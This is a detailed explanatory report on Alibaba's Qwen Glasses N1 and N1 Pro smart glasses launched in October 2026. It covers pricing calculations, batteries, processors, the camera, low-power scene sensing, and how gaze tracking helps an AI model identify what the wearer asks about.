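# Alibaba's Qwen Glasses N1 and N1 Pro: the October 2026 launch, the technology and the rivalry with Meta

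## What Alibaba launched on 13 October 2026

On 13 October 2026 the Chinese technology company Alibaba launched two pairs of smart glasses, the Qwen Glasses N1 and N1 Pro, at an event in its home city of Hangzhou. Both look like ordinary spectacles at a glance. The frames hold a camera, microphones and speakers, so the wearer can take photographs and video, ask Alibaba's AI assistant questions, and have it translate a conversation or write up a meeting. Sales began the same day on Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall, the rival retailer JD.com and the short-video app Douyin. *千问三款AI硬件开售，眼镜、耳机“物理助攻”Personal Agent* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists these shops. Pre-orders had opened in late September, according to *알리바바 큐원 N1 안경, 메타와 비슷한 가격에 50MP 카메라 달고 화면은 뺐다* (송, 2026), an article for the Korean news site Wikitree.

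Alibaba built its business on online shopping. It also runs the map app Amap, the travel service Fliggy and a large cloud-computing business. It has close ties to Alipay, one of the two payment apps that dominate everyday spending in China, and holds a minority stake in Alipay's owner, Ant Group, which grew out of Alibaba. Caixin Global's *Alibaba's Quark Unit Launches AI Glasses Powered by Qianwen Model* (2025) put Alibaba's planned spending on cloud and AI infrastructure at more than 380 billion yuan over three years. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils AI Glasses in Expanding Push into Gadgets* (2026), Alibaba wants to supply every layer of AI in China, from data centres and software to the products people hold or wear.

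Qwen (千问 in Chinese) is the name of both a unit inside Alibaba and the flagship AI model that the unit develops, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025). Since November 2025, it has also been the name of a consumer app, an assistant that people talk or type to. The app drew more than 10 million users within about a week of its release, according to The Star's *Alibaba releases Quark smart glasses with its Qwen AI built in* (2025). The N1 glasses come from the Qwen unit and run the Qwen assistant.

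The N1 and N1 Pro are display-free camera glasses, with a camera, microphones and speakers but nothing shown in the lens. The wearer speaks and listens, and has to use the phone to read anything. Some other smart glasses project text or pictures into the lens, such as subtitles or direction arrows. 财新网's *阿里千问发布新一代AI眼镜及耳机 AI公司为何看好智能硬件？* (2026), the launch report of the business magazine Caixin, pointed out an odd combination in the more expensive model, which can follow the wearer's eyes but has no screen.

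### The two models and the earbuds

The N1 and N1 Pro have the same camera and chips, and most of the same software. The fullest account of their differences is *阿里千问上新AI眼镜！实测用眼睛 “硬控”，2218元起* (2026) by 智东西, a Chinese technology site that had a Pro for a week before the launch.

| | N1 | N1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Price before discounts, standard set | 2,899 yuan (some reports: 2,999) | 3,399 yuan (some reports: 3,499) |
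| Price at launch after discount and subsidy | 2,218 yuan | 2,600 yuan |
| Display | None | None |
| Camera | 50 megapixels, 4K video | Same |
| Chips | Qualcomm Snapdragon AR1, BES2800, Himax HX6538 | Same |
| Always-on scene sensing | Yes | Yes |
| Translation, meeting notes, travel reminders | Yes | Yes |
| Swappable battery | Yes | Yes |
| Battery life in mixed use (Alibaba's figure) | 9 hours | 8 hours |
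| Gaze tracking | No | Yes |
| Iris verification for payments | No | Yes |
| Pulse, blood oxygen and skin temperature | No | Yes |

For always-on scene sensing, a low-power chip continuously processes greyscale images to recognise the kind of place the wearer is in, such as a railway station. Gaze tracking, which estimates where the wearer is looking, and iris verification, which checks the wearer's identity, share a small eye-facing camera. Sensors in the nose pad and the bridge of the frame take the body readings. All the Pro's main additions need parts that the N1 lacks, so a software update cannot add them to the cheaper model.

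智东西 counts three additions, the ones at the foot of the table. *阿里千问N1系列AI眼镜发布* (2026), from the technology site IT之家 (IT Home), counts five, adding an AI interpretation of the health data and a relaxation feature that generates music to suit the wearer's estimated stress and mood. 智东西 describes the music feature among the functions of the whole series. It is unclear whether N1 owners get it, though without the Pro's pulse sensor the glasses would have little data for estimating stress.

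Most of these specifications come from Alibaba, and the launch-day reports repeat its battery-life figures without testing them. *阿里的秘密藏在40g里* (2026), by a reporter from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) who attended the event, describes a pair on display at Alibaba's Xixi campus in Hangzhou as weighing about 40 grams and looking much like normal prescription glasses.

Alibaba launched a third product at the same event, the Qwen Clip, a 1,099-yuan pair of earbuds that clip to the edge of the ear and leave the ear canal open. Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Qwen Deepens Personal Agent Push With New AI Glasses, Earbuds* (2026) says that Qwen developed the earbuds with Bose, the American audio company. 智东西 reports that Bose helped tune the sound.

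The Clip translates 89 languages in real time, transcribes speech and turns it into notes. It also takes spoken requests for longer tasks. 紫牛新闻's *视频｜千问发布 AI 眼镜、AI 耳机三款 Personal Agent 全新硬件* (2026) gives the example of a commuter who asks for a report on a product launch. The assistant does the research in the background, and the earbuds announce when it has finished. The wearer can also schedule tasks, such as a digest of industry news at nine every morning. By the company's figures, each earbud weighs 5.5 grams and runs for more than nine hours on a charge, or about 40 hours with the charging case. The open design rules out active noise cancelling. The Clip costs about half the launch price of an N1 and suits someone who wants translation and notes without a camera on their face.

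### What the glasses cost

Reported launch prices differ by 100 yuan for each model. IT之家 lists the standard sets at 2,899 yuan for the N1 and 3,399 yuan for the N1 Pro. Bloomberg lists the N1 at 2,999 yuan (about $450), which it describes as the starting price before discounts, and the Pro at 3,499 yuan.

The number of reports giving each pair of prices does not show which pair is correct. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen N1 AI glasses with swappable batteries* (2026) gives the lower pair but credits IT Home, so it is not independent support. 송 found the same split in English-language coverage. The gadget site TechEBlog gave the lower pair, while the trade site eWeek took the higher pair from launch material issued by Qualcomm China, part of the company that makes the glasses' main processor. The higher pair is therefore unlikely to be one reporter's mistake.

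What buyers paid in October is much clearer. 吕, Yicai Global and 虎嗅网 all give 2,218 yuan for the standard N1 and 2,600 yuan for the standard Pro, after a limited-time discount and the national subsidy. The subsidy, a Chinese government rebate on certain consumer goods, has covered smart glasses since 2026, at 15% of the selling price up to 500 yuan per item.

These final prices allow a check on the starting ones. The subsidy alone would bring 2,899 yuan down to 2,464, so the shops must have taken off something more. A launch discount of 10%, followed by the subsidy, gives:

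- N1: 2,899 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 2,217.7 yuan
- N1 Pro: 3,399 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 2,600.2 yuan

Both results match the reported prices to the nearest yuan. The same steps applied to Bloomberg's figures of 2,999 and 3,499 yuan give 2,294 and 2,677 yuan, which match neither reported price. Shops would have needed discounts of 13.0% and 12.6% to get from Bloomberg's figures to the prices buyers paid, and retailers seldom set discounts that way.

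The 10% discount is an inference. 紫牛新闻, whose article stays close to the company's launch text, mentions a limited-time offer but gives no rate. The Pro's price adds some support, because it also fixes the order of the discount and the subsidy. Fifteen per cent of the full 3,399 yuan is 510 yuan, which is over the 500-yuan cap. The subsidy falls below 500 yuan and the total comes to 2,600 only if the shops take the discount off first.

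Alibaba also sells each model in a long-battery set, and here the simple sum fails.

| Set | List price (IT Home) | After 10% off and subsidy | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1, standard | 2,899 | 2,218 | 2,218 |
| N1 Pro, standard | 3,399 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| N1, long-battery | 3,297 | 2,522 | 2,446 |
| N1 Pro, long-battery | 3,797 | 2,917 | 2,829 |

The calculation works for the last two rows if the shops first took a further 99 yuan off the long-battery sets. Then 3,198 × 0.90 × 0.85 makes 2,446 yuan, and 3,698 × 0.90 × 0.85 makes 2,829. (吕 gives 2,827 yuan for the most expensive set, a negligible difference.) Flat reductions like this are common in Chinese online shops, and one might also explain the 100-yuan disagreement. If 2,999 yuan was the official price and every shop listed the N1 at 100 yuan less from the first day, both sets of reporters were right. None of the reports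 confirms this. The lower pair of prices is the better guide to what the shops charged, since the final prices can be calculated from it.

The launch prices also include a temporary 10% discount. Once it ends, a buyer who still qualifies for the subsidy would pay 2,464 yuan for the N1 and, because the subsidy is capped, 2,899 yuan for the Pro. The gap between the models would then widen from 382 yuan to 435.

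### Alibaba's earlier glasses

Alibaba had been selling glasses for less than a year. Its first pairs were branded Quark, after its web browser. The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Quark AI Glasses and a new AI Chat Assistant* reported a starting price of 4,699 yuan, with pre-orders from 24 October 2025 and deliveries due in December. The full launch followed on 27 November with two models. The Quark S1, which had small displays in the lenses, started at 3,799 yuan, and the display-free Quark G1 started at 1,899 yuan.

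吕 describes those November figures as the lowest prices a buyer could get, which would explain part of the difference from 4,699 yuan. The national subsidy did not yet cover smart glasses, so the reduction must have come from another source. Alibaba's glasses had therefore already sold for well below their advertised price before October 2026.

The Quark glasses already had the links to other Alibaba services that the company now promotes in the N1. Alibaba Cloud announced them in November 2025 with links to Alipay, Taobao, Amap and Fliggy, as well as translation, meeting notes and price recognition. They used the Qwen model but did not yet carry its name.

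In December 2025 Alibaba reorganised, putting the Qwen app, Quark and its AI hardware into one consumer business group under a vice-president, Wu Jia. The first Qwen-branded glasses, the Qwen G1, appeared in March 2026 at the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. They went on sale in China on 8 March for as little as 1,997 yuan after subsidies, according to Alibaba Cloud. In April a software update let wearers order food through Taobao's fast-delivery service, pay for parking and top up a phone by voice.

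A Qwen S1 seems to have followed that month at 3,499 yuan. The date and price come from 李 (2026), *2218元的千问眼镜开卖，阿里想抢Meta进不来的窗口*, a self-published column and a weak source, though other reports confirm that Qwen sells an S1. By the column's count, the N1 was the third pair of Qwen glasses in 2026. After subsidies, the N1 cost 221 yuan more at launch than the G1 had in March.

Qwen first showed the N1 publicly in September 2026 at the Bund Summit in Shanghai, where it kept the glasses mostly covered in the AI payments section of the exhibition. TechNode's *Alibaba Qwen previews N1 AI glasses with iris recognition and no display* (2026) reported that they would probably recognise the wearer's iris, with fewer than one false match in a million, and that the lack of a display might make them cheaper than the S1. The N1 was indeed cheaper than the S1, but iris recognition came only with the Pro,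 a model the September report did not mention.

### Sale outside China

Alibaba Cloud promised an international version of the Qwen glasses within 2026, but it made that promise in March with the G1, seven months before the N1 launched. On 16 October 송 reported that the N1 and N1 Pro were on sale only in China, and no overseas release seems to have followed by early December. Alibaba has not published a sales target for either model or for the earbuds.

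## Camera, swappable batteries and always-on scene sensing

Smart glasses have to be light enough to wear all day, so their batteries have to be small. Ordinary spectacles weigh 20 to 30 grams. 凤凰网's *实测六款智能眼镜 到底谁能取代手机？* (May 2026) compared six smart pairs that weighed between 36 and 53 grams by their makers' figures. Alibaba's Quark glasses were among the heaviest at 51 grams. The N1 series is lighter, at about 40 grams, though 雷峰网's *千问AI硬件* gives 44 grams for the Pro. Two small batteries in the arms power everything in the frame, including three processors.

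### The batteries and how long they last

Each arm holds one battery. 智东西 reports that the wearer can replace the right-hand one without taking the glasses off, and that the glasses keep working during the change. The left-hand battery presumably powers them during that time. *Alibaba N1 Pro brings eye tracking to smartglasses* (2026) is by the virtual-reality blogger Skarredghost, who had not tried the N1 but had handled an earlier Alibaba pair in Hangzhou and found its battery easy to swap.

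Two sources suggest that the reported battery capacity of 272 milliampere-hours (mAh) is for a single battery, not the pair. 송, citing eWeek, gives the figure right after describing the two-battery design, so it could be read as the total. But RFID世界网's *阿里千问新款AI眼镜N1系列今日亮相，支持4K录制，健康监测能力太强了* (2026), a preview from September, describes one small removable 272 mAh battery in the temple and says the N1 keeps the swappable design of the earlier Qwen G1. TechEBlog's *Qwen Glasses AI MWC 2026* describes that earlier generation as having a 272 mAh pack in each arm.

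The figure is therefore almost certainly for one battery. If the two are identical, the glasses hold 544 mAh in total. The total would be lower if the left battery is smaller and fixed, which is possible because 智东西 mentions swapping only the right one.

Multiplying the capacity by the voltage gives the stored energy. Small lithium batteries usually supply about 3.8 volts, so one 272 mAh battery holds about 1.03 watt-hours. Dividing that energy by Alibaba's running times gives the average power that the whole device can use, in milliwatts (mW):

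| | One 272 mAh battery | Two 272 mAh batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Stored energy | 1.03 Wh | 2.07 Wh |
| Average power, N1 (9 hours of use) | 115 mW | 230 mW |
| Average power, N1 Pro (8 hours of use) | 129 mW | 258 mW |
| Average power, N1 on standby (25 hours) | 41 mW | 83 mW |

These are small amounts. A phone with a 5,000 mAh battery stores about nine times as much energy as both temple batteries together.

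The Pro runs for an hour less than the N1. RFID世界网 attributes this to the eye-tracking and health-sensing parts. By the calculations above, those parts add between 14 and 29 mW to the average power draw, if Alibaba measured both models under the same conditions.

Reports disagree about what the nine hours measure. IT之家 describes them as combined running time, which usually means a mix of activities, while Skarredghost gives nine hours of continuous music streaming. Streaming music doesn't use the camera, so if Skarredghost is right, the glasses would run for less time on a day with a lot of filming.

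A portable battery case holds another 700 mAh, enough to refill one temple battery about two and a half times, ignoring charging losses. Running time on one charge matters less to someone who owns the case or a spare battery than it does with sealed glasses, but the wearer has to carry the extra part and keep it charged.

The batteries also affect how the glasses feel. In the Quark pair that 凤凰网 tested, the battery sat at the far end of the temple, which kept the front of the temple almost as thin as on normal glasses but put slight pressure on the ear. 智东西 reports that the Pro distributes its weight evenly between front and back and has temples about 8 mm wide. It found the pair fairly comfortable, with no obvious slipping.

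### Three processors

A processor fast enough for 4K video uses far more energy than simple jobs need. Alibaba therefore divides the work among three chips, so the more powerful ones can idle while a smaller one keeps running.

| Processor | Maker | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon AR1 (first generation) | Qualcomm, United States | Photographs, video and heavy computation |
| BES2800 | Bestechnic (恒玄), China | Bluetooth, sound and other everyday tasks |
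| WiseEye HX6538 | Himax (奇景), Taiwan | Low-power recognition of the surroundings |

智东西 gives this division of labour. Many camera glasses use the AR1, including one of Meta's models. Qualcomm's *Meta Oakley HSTN* describes it as the company's first chip of its type built specifically for smart glasses, with two image signal processors, the circuits that turn a sensor's raw readings into a picture. When the wearer is only listening to music or making a call, the BES2800 can handle most of the processing.

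The Himax chip is new. Alibaba's first glasses had only the Qualcomm and Bestechnic processors, according to TechNode's *Alibaba to launch its first AI glasses this week* (2025). Those processors could recognise an object when the wearer asked about it, but one of these larger chips would have had to run continuously to keep track of the surroundings all day.

### The camera

The main camera has a 50-megapixel sensor, meaning it has about 50 million light-sensitive points. The pixel count limits how much detail a photograph can hold, but a good picture also needs enough light. On a sensor of a given size, more pixels means smaller pixels, which each collect less light. Collecting enough light is harder in glasses because the sensor and lens have to fit in the rim. 智东西 describes the lens in detail but does not give the size of the sensor, so the pixel count is little help in judging how the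 camera performs in the dark.

In dim conditions the camera combines each group of four neighbouring pixels into one, which collects more light and reduces random speckle. A 50-megapixel sensor used this way produces only 12.5 megapixels of separate detail, so the headline figure applies mainly to well-lit scenes.

The lens has six elements, one of glass and five of plastic. Plastic is light and easy to mould into complicated curves, but it changes shape slightly as it warms up, which can shift the focus. The glass element counters this shift. Coatings on the lens reduce reflections and stray light.

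The glasses do only part of the image processing and leave the heavy computation to more powerful machines. They save the sensor's unprocessed (RAW) data in compressed form and send it to the wearer's phone. At ten bits per pixel, an uncompressed full frame would take up about 62 megabytes, a lot to send wirelessly on a small battery. The phone then improves the exposure and colour and adjusts the composition. Alibaba's servers can refine the picture further, partly with generative AI. Sample photographs therefore reflect the software as well as the camera, and generative processing can add plausible detail that the lens never captured.

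The N1 series records video in 4K at 30 frames per second or in 1080p at 60. A 4K frame needs only about 8.3 megapixels, so the large sensor has spare pixels that electronic stabilisation can use. The software crops each frame and shifts the crop to cancel out head movements, with separate modes for everyday use and sport. It can also keep the horizon level.

智东西 found the Pro's photographs clear but criticised its live photos, which are still pictures with a few seconds of movement attached. On a phone, the clip usually includes the moments just before the shutter press. The Pro started recording only after the shot, so the clip missed the moment that had prompted the picture. 智东西 hoped a software update would fix this.

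Energy use may make that difficult. A phone's camera is already running while its owner frames the shot on the screen, so the phone can keep the last second or two of images. Glasses without a display have no viewfinder, so the main camera can stay off until the wearer asks for a picture. Recording the moments beforehand would mean keeping it on. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the rest of the design.

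The evidence on night photography is second-hand. Skarredghost reports that testers at the Chinese publication VR AR World found the pictures pretty good even at night, and thought the same of a sample shot from the Pro. A few selected pictures can show that the camera is able to take a good night photograph, but not how often it does. Neither VR AR World's verdict nor 智东西's included measurements or a controlled comparison. Without such evidence, the difference in pixel count from the 12-megapixel camera on Meta's glasses doesn't establish which takes better pictures.

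### How always-on scene sensing works

Most camera glasses start looking when the wearer gives a command. The N1 series can also monitor its surroundings in the background, once the wearer has switched the function on. 雁秋 (2026), in *千问最新款AI硬件，走出一种“看眼色”路线*, a report for the technology site DoNews, describes the sequence. With the details that Himax has published, it runs as follows:

1. The glasses produce a stream of greyscale frames. These carry much less information than colour photographs, but enough to tell a railway station from an office.
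2. The Himax chip analyses the frames on the glasses themselves, using a small vision model that Alibaba developed. It looks for people, events or kinds of place that matter to the tasks the wearer has set up.
3. If it finds nothing relevant, the main system stays off and the chip carries on with the next frames.
4. If it finds something, it wakes the main system, which can combine the result with other information, such as sound or a train booking, and act on it.

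Engineers call this staged wake-up. A rough, low-power check runs all the time, and a check that uses more power runs only when the first one triggers it.

송 reports that Himax announced the chip's use in the N1 series on 14 October 2026, the day after the launch. The Taiwanese reporter 李 (2026), in *奇景WiseEye導入千問AI眼鏡N1、低功耗感知助延長續航*, dates the announcement to 18 October, but 송's article had already appeared by then, so the earlier date is more reliable. Himax says the HX6538 performs recognition in real time on as little as 5 mW.

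The chip, the smallest of the three processors, contains two kinds of processor designed by the British company Arm. The Cortex-M55 is a small general-purpose core. The Ethos-U55 is a neural-network accelerator that does the repetitive arithmetic of image recognition with less energy than a general-purpose core. According to Arm, this generation of Himax chips has two Cortex-M55 cores, a slower one for tasks that run continuously and a faster one for heavier work.

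The chip also saves power by working without external memory. It has about 2.5 megabytes of built-in memory, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Himax demonstration of on device AI with innovative end point computer vision* (2024). A greyscale frame of 320 by 240 pixels, a plausible size for this kind of task, takes up about 77 kilobytes and fits easily, but a full picture from the main camera would not fit.

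A chip that draws 5 mW uses 45 mWh over nine hours, about 4% of the energy in one 272 mAh battery or 2% of that in two. If Alibaba measured the nine-hour battery life with sensing off, turning it on would shorten that time by only roughly 10 to 25 minutes.

However, the 5 mW figure is a minimum, and 李 points out that it covers only the sensing computation, not the whole glasses. The camera that supplies the frames also needs power, as do the microphones when a task depends on sound. The chip's own consumption varies with the task too. At a trade event in 2024, Himax showed the HX6538 tracking 468 points on a human face at 88 mW. Nine hours at that rate would use more than three-quarters of one temple battery. The low figure therefore depends on keeping the chip to simple tasks, such as identifying the type of room.

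False alarms could use more energy than the sensing itself. If the main system drew one watt and stayed awake for ten seconds each time, each wake-up would use about 2.8 milliwatt-hours, and 16 of them would match the sensing chip's consumption for the whole nine hours. A stricter model would trigger fewer false alarms but miss real events. Neither Alibaba nor Himax appears to have published an error rate for the scene recognition.

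In its launch text, as 紫牛新闻 reported it, Alibaba presents the low-power sensing chip as an industry first. But Himax's chief executive, Jordan Wu, said in a statement quoted by 송 that a leading global technology company had already adopted WiseEye chips in its latest smart glasses. Wu was referring to the product family, so Alibaba may still be the first to use this model, although the general approach was not new.

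### Sensing and recording

Alibaba stresses that sensing and recording are separate. According to 雁秋, the main colour camera takes the photographs and video that the wearer wants to keep, while the greyscale frames are used only to work out where the wearer is. Himax also says the sensing path is independent of normal photography. It is unclear whether the greyscale frames come from a second camera or from the main one in a low-power mode.

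The separation saves energy because the glasses can recognise a station without the Snapdragon chip processing a colour image. It also helps somewhat with privacy, since the glasses can analyse a frame without storing it as a photograph.

But scene sensing can still trigger a recording. An N1 series feature captures everyday moments, such as breakfast, a cat or a sunset, and arranges them into a comic-style album. 智东西 says that the wearer has to turn it on. Once it is on, the glasses take pictures automatically, and these are recordings like any other. What the glasses keep therefore depends on the wearer's settings and Alibaba's terms as well as the hardware.

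### What Alibaba means by "proactive"

Alibaba promotes the sensing system as a way to make the glasses proactive. Song Gang, a vice-president of the Qwen unit, said at the launch that the unit's hardware should move AI from waiting for instructions to offering help, according to Yicai Global.

As 雁秋 recalled, the company gave a narrower definition at the same event. It explained that the user defines a task in advance, and the glasses carry it out when the user's hands are busy. The AI does not make decisions on its own, and important steps, such as sending a message or making a payment, still need confirmation.

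When Alibaba introduced proactive services for its earlier glasses in May 2026, Alibaba Cloud described a more ambitious system that would learn the user's preferences and habits, combine them with the time, place and surroundings, and act before being asked. The October version is closer to an ordinary automation rule, in which an event triggers an action, though the event can now be something the glasses detect visually.

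The station reminder is one of Alibaba's two main examples. The wearer first gives the glasses access to a travel booking. When the wearer enters a railway station, the glasses recognise the surroundings, check the booking, and read out the departure time and the ticket gate. 雷峰网 describes further prompts that give the gate at the security check and the carriage and seat number on the platform, without the wearer speaking or looking at the phone.

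In this case the camera could add only finer timing, since the train, time and seat all come from the booking, and a phone can already tell from its location that its owner has reached the station. Satellite positioning works poorly indoors, but a camera may be able to tell the security hall from the platform. Hearing the right detail at the right moment would help a traveller whose hands are full. A badly timed prompt would do little harm, since the traveller could ignore it.

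雁秋 points out that the glasses can recognise a station but cannot tell whether the wearer is in a hurry. The departure time on a booking gives some indication for a traveller, but not for someone who has come to meet a friend. The published accounts describe what the reminder should do, but not a tester using it on a journey.

The second example, automatic meeting notes, requires more of the system, and reports differ on what the glasses do. In September, RFID世界网 wrote that they would notice a meeting room and remind the wearer to start recording. By the launch, 虎嗅网 said the glasses would start the notes themselves if the wearer had set up the task beforehand. The difference matters because an automatic start made by mistake would record a conversation that nobody meant to record, while a mistaken reminder would only annoy the wearer briefly.

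雁秋's main objection applies here, because the glasses can detect that the wearer is in a meeting room but not whether the people there are holding a meeting or just chatting. 智东西 and 雁秋 both report that the glasses also analyse the sound in the room before they start, which partly answers the objection. Sound can rule out an empty room or one where somebody is working in silence, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a meeting from a chat, because both involve several people talking at a table. The rule could also miss a meeting held in a café or at someone's desk.

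A calendar entry showing a meeting due to start at ten would help, just as the booking does at the station. The camera and microphones could then confirm that the meeting had begun. In May, Alibaba mentioned the user's schedule as one source of information for the morning commute, but accounts of the meeting function mention only images and sound. Until the glasses have better evidence that a meeting is under way, the reminder described in September is safer because it lets the wearer decide whether to record.

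## Gaze tracking as a way of pointing

The N1 Pro uses gaze tracking to identify which painting, product or line of text the wearer wants to ask about. It uses images of the eyes to estimate where the wearer is looking. Always-on scene sensing cannot single out an item this way, because it identifies only the kind of place the wearer is in.

Glasses without gaze tracking can only use the direction of the head to estimate what the wearer is looking at, because the outward camera moves with the frame. Head direction is often enough to tell whether the wearer is looking at a shop window or the street. It is a poor guide to where they are looking on a page of text, since people can move their eyes down a page while keeping their head almost still. Iris verification also uses images of the eyes, but to confirm the wearer's identity.

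### From a picture of the eye to a point in the scene

Many eye trackers work in roughly five steps:

1. A small infrared lamp lights the eye. The wearer cannot see the light, but the camera can, even in a dark room.
2. The camera photographs the eye. The pupil appears as a dark disc, and the lamp leaves a bright reflection on the cornea, the clear curved front of the eye.
3. Software fits a simple model of the eye to the image, usually treating the cornea as part of a sphere, and calculates which way the eye points.
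4. Calibration corrects the result for the individual. The most sensitive part of the retina lies slightly off-centre, so a person's true line of sight differs by several degrees from the direction the eye appears to point. The wearer looks at a few known points, and the software stores the difference.
5. The software maps the corrected line of sight onto the outward camera's picture.

The reflection in step 2 helps the software tell a turn of the eye from a shift of the glasses. The pupil moves much further across the image than the reflection does when the eye turns, but the two move more nearly together when the glasses slip. The pupil sits about 10 mm in front of the eye's centre of rotation, so a turn of 1 degree moves it by less than 0.2 mm. If the software relied on the pupil's position alone, it would mistake a 1 mm slip for a turn of nearly 6 degrees.

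Step 5 depends on distance, because the outward camera and the eye view the scene from different places. If the camera sits 4 cm to the side of the eye, the direction to a menu 40 cm away differs by 5.7 degrees between the two, compared with 1.1 degrees for an object 2 metres away. Skarredghost reports that the Pro has a camera tracking each eye. Eyes turn inward to look at something close, so tracking both would give an estimate of the distance.

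*From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes a research system that shows an AI model where the wearer is looking. It uses Meta's experimental Aria glasses, which have two cameras facing the eyes and one facing outward. The software draws a translucent red dot on the outward camera's picture at the point of gaze. It also gives the model a close-up of that point, a square of 200 by 200 pixels cropped from a picture 2,880 pixels wide.

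Alibaba has confirmed less about the Pro. 定焦One's *千问新一代AI硬件发布，搭载极豪科技眼动交互方案* (2026), which reads like the supplier's own announcement, names the Chinese company 极豪科技 (Jihao) as the source of the eye-tracking system. It confirms the infrared light and the eye camera and describes software that matches the gaze to a word or object. It calls the gaze estimation entirely AI-driven and does not mention corneal reflections, an eye model or calibration. A neural network can learn to estimate gaze directly from eye images, so the Pro may not use an explicit eye model. Some personal calibration still seems likely, because the software would otherwise have to infer each wearer's offset.

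### What one degree means on a menu

The camera module measures less than 1.7 mm on a side and, according to 雷峰网, sits inside the frame near the nose pad. 智东西 reports that Alibaba's launch presentation gave an error below 1 degree in the central part of the view, in light from 0 to 100,000 lux (darkness to direct sunlight). In complete darkness, the module could still use infrared light to detect where the eye points, but the outward camera would have no visible scene to match the gaze to.

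An error below 1 degree would be good for consumer glasses. *Eye Gaze as a Signal for Conveying User Attention* (Wilson, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) gives a median error of 1.5 degrees for the Aria glasses and lists slippage and differences between people among the causes of error in wearable trackers. 定焦One mentions continuing work on lens reflections and movement while walking, but gives no separate accuracy figures for these conditions or for the edge of the view, where eye trackers are usually less accurate.

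The error on an object is its distance multiplied by the tangent of the angular error. The table includes 3 degrees to show the effect of poorer tracking, for example after the glasses have slipped.

| Distance | Example | 1 degree of error | 3 degrees of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | Menu in the hand | 7 mm | 2.1 cm |
| 1 m | Product on a shelf | 1.7 cm | 5.2 cm |
| 2 m | Museum exhibit | 3.5 cm | 10.5 cm |

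This is accurate enough for household objects. Wilson and colleagues, most of them at Meta's research division, analysed about three hours of recordings of people cooking, cleaning and working in a furnished apartment. The objects people looked at within 2 metres had an average apparent radius of about 4 degrees, so a tracker with an error of 1 degree would usually identify the right one.

Alibaba's own example is harder. As 紫牛新闻 describes it, the wearer looks at a foreign menu in a café and asks "what is this item?", and the glasses speak the translation. Suppose the dishes are listed 8 mm apart and the software picks the line nearest the estimated gaze point. At a distance of 40 cm, it picks the right line only if the vertical error is under 4 mm, or 0.57 degrees. An error of 1 degree would put the point on the next dish. At the stated accuracy, the software is certain to pick the right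 line only if the dishes are at least 14 mm apart.

雷峰网 takes the 1-degree figure to mean that the glasses can tell which dish's price a wearer is asking about. This should work on a widely spaced menu, but a dense one needs better accuracy than Alibaba promises. 定焦One says the system can even identify the single word the wearer is looking at. That may often be true, since 1 degree is an upper limit and the usual error could be much smaller. Software can average many gaze readings to reduce jitter, though this doesn't correct a constant offset. If someone asks for a price, the software can also ignore the restaurant's address and the section headings.

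The few reports from testers are favourable. According to Skarredghost, VR AR World's testers found that the glasses usually picked the right target even when several were close together, but sometimes made mistakes. 智东西 found eye control a novelty during its week with the Pro but did not measure its accuracy. 雁秋 tried the glasses at the launch and described the menu example but did not report how often the tracking worked. None of these testers published a count of correct answers on menus with different line spacings, which would settle much of the uncertainty.

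### What gaze adds for an AI model

The assistant receives the wearer's question and the outward camera's picture, but it often can't tell what the wearer means by "this". 界面新闻's *千问新一代AI眼镜亮相，支持眼动追踪、虹膜支付* (2026), which covered the September preview, described a visitor looking at an exhibit and asking about it, with the AI using the visitor's gaze to identify the exhibit. Without gaze tracking, the visitor would have to describe the object or move closer until it filled the picture.

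*In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. The researchers wrote 1,757 questions about 913 videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, mostly of everyday activities such as cooking. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%. They tested seven models with and without records of where the wearer had looked. One of the models was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an earlier member of Alibaba's Qwen family.

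| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video only | 60.5% |
| Video with gaze that the model guessed from the pictures | 61.5% |
| Video with measured gaze, shown as a heat map | 66.3% |
| People, with gaze points marked on the video | 83.8% |

The second row is the most relevant to the choice between the N1 and the Pro. The N1 has no eye cameras, so it could only estimate the wearer's gaze from the outward-facing camera's picture. In this test, estimated gaze added 1 percentage point, while measured gaze added almost 6.

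But the test probably overstates how much gaze data helps. The researchers used AI models to write the questions from video frames and gaze coordinates, and some questions are directly about what the wearer looked at next. Training also helped more than gaze data did. When the researchers trained a much smaller Qwen model on about 500 of the questions, its score on other videos, without any gaze data, rose from 54.0% to 69.5%. A newer model with suitable training might therefore gain less from eye cameras than these figures suggest, at least on questions of this kind.

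Wilson and colleagues tested a different use of gaze tracking, giving the model a history of earlier glances. They showed 919 pictures to Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and asked it which visible object the wearer was looking at. It was right 10.3% of the time from the picture alone and 24.8% when it also had a list of the last six objects the wearer had looked at. Even with the history, the model was wrong about three times out of four, so a direct measurement of the current gaze is far more useful for a question about "this".

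Even accurate gaze tracking may not capture everything needed to answer a question. If a diner looks at a dish on a menu and asks whether it contains nuts, the answer may be in a footnote at the bottom. *GazeLens for Efficient Egocentric Video Question Answering* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this problem. The system condenses each video frame into two summaries, one of the whole scene and one that blends the area around the gaze point with its surroundings. The question determines how much weight the gaze area gets. On the StreamGaze benchmark, this method was more accurate than giving the model the full grid of image data.

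### Checking the choice without a screen

A headset with a display can highlight the object the software has selected, but a Pro wearer has to work out the selection from the spoken answer. This is a weakness with foreign menus. A diner who does not read the language cannot easily tell if the glasses have translated the line below the intended one, because the wrong dish sounds as plausible as the right one. It would help if the glasses read out the original name and its position on the page before the translation.

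Zhang, Todi and colleagues (2026), in *Gazeify Then Voiceify*, tested a similar form of confirmation. They imitated display-free glasses with a Meta Quest Pro headset that added nothing to the wearer's view. In a room set up like a coffee shop, 23 people each tried to select 36 objects. Participants looked at an object and pressed a button, and the system described aloud what it had selected. If the description sounded wrong, they could correct it by voice, for example by asking for the cup on the left.

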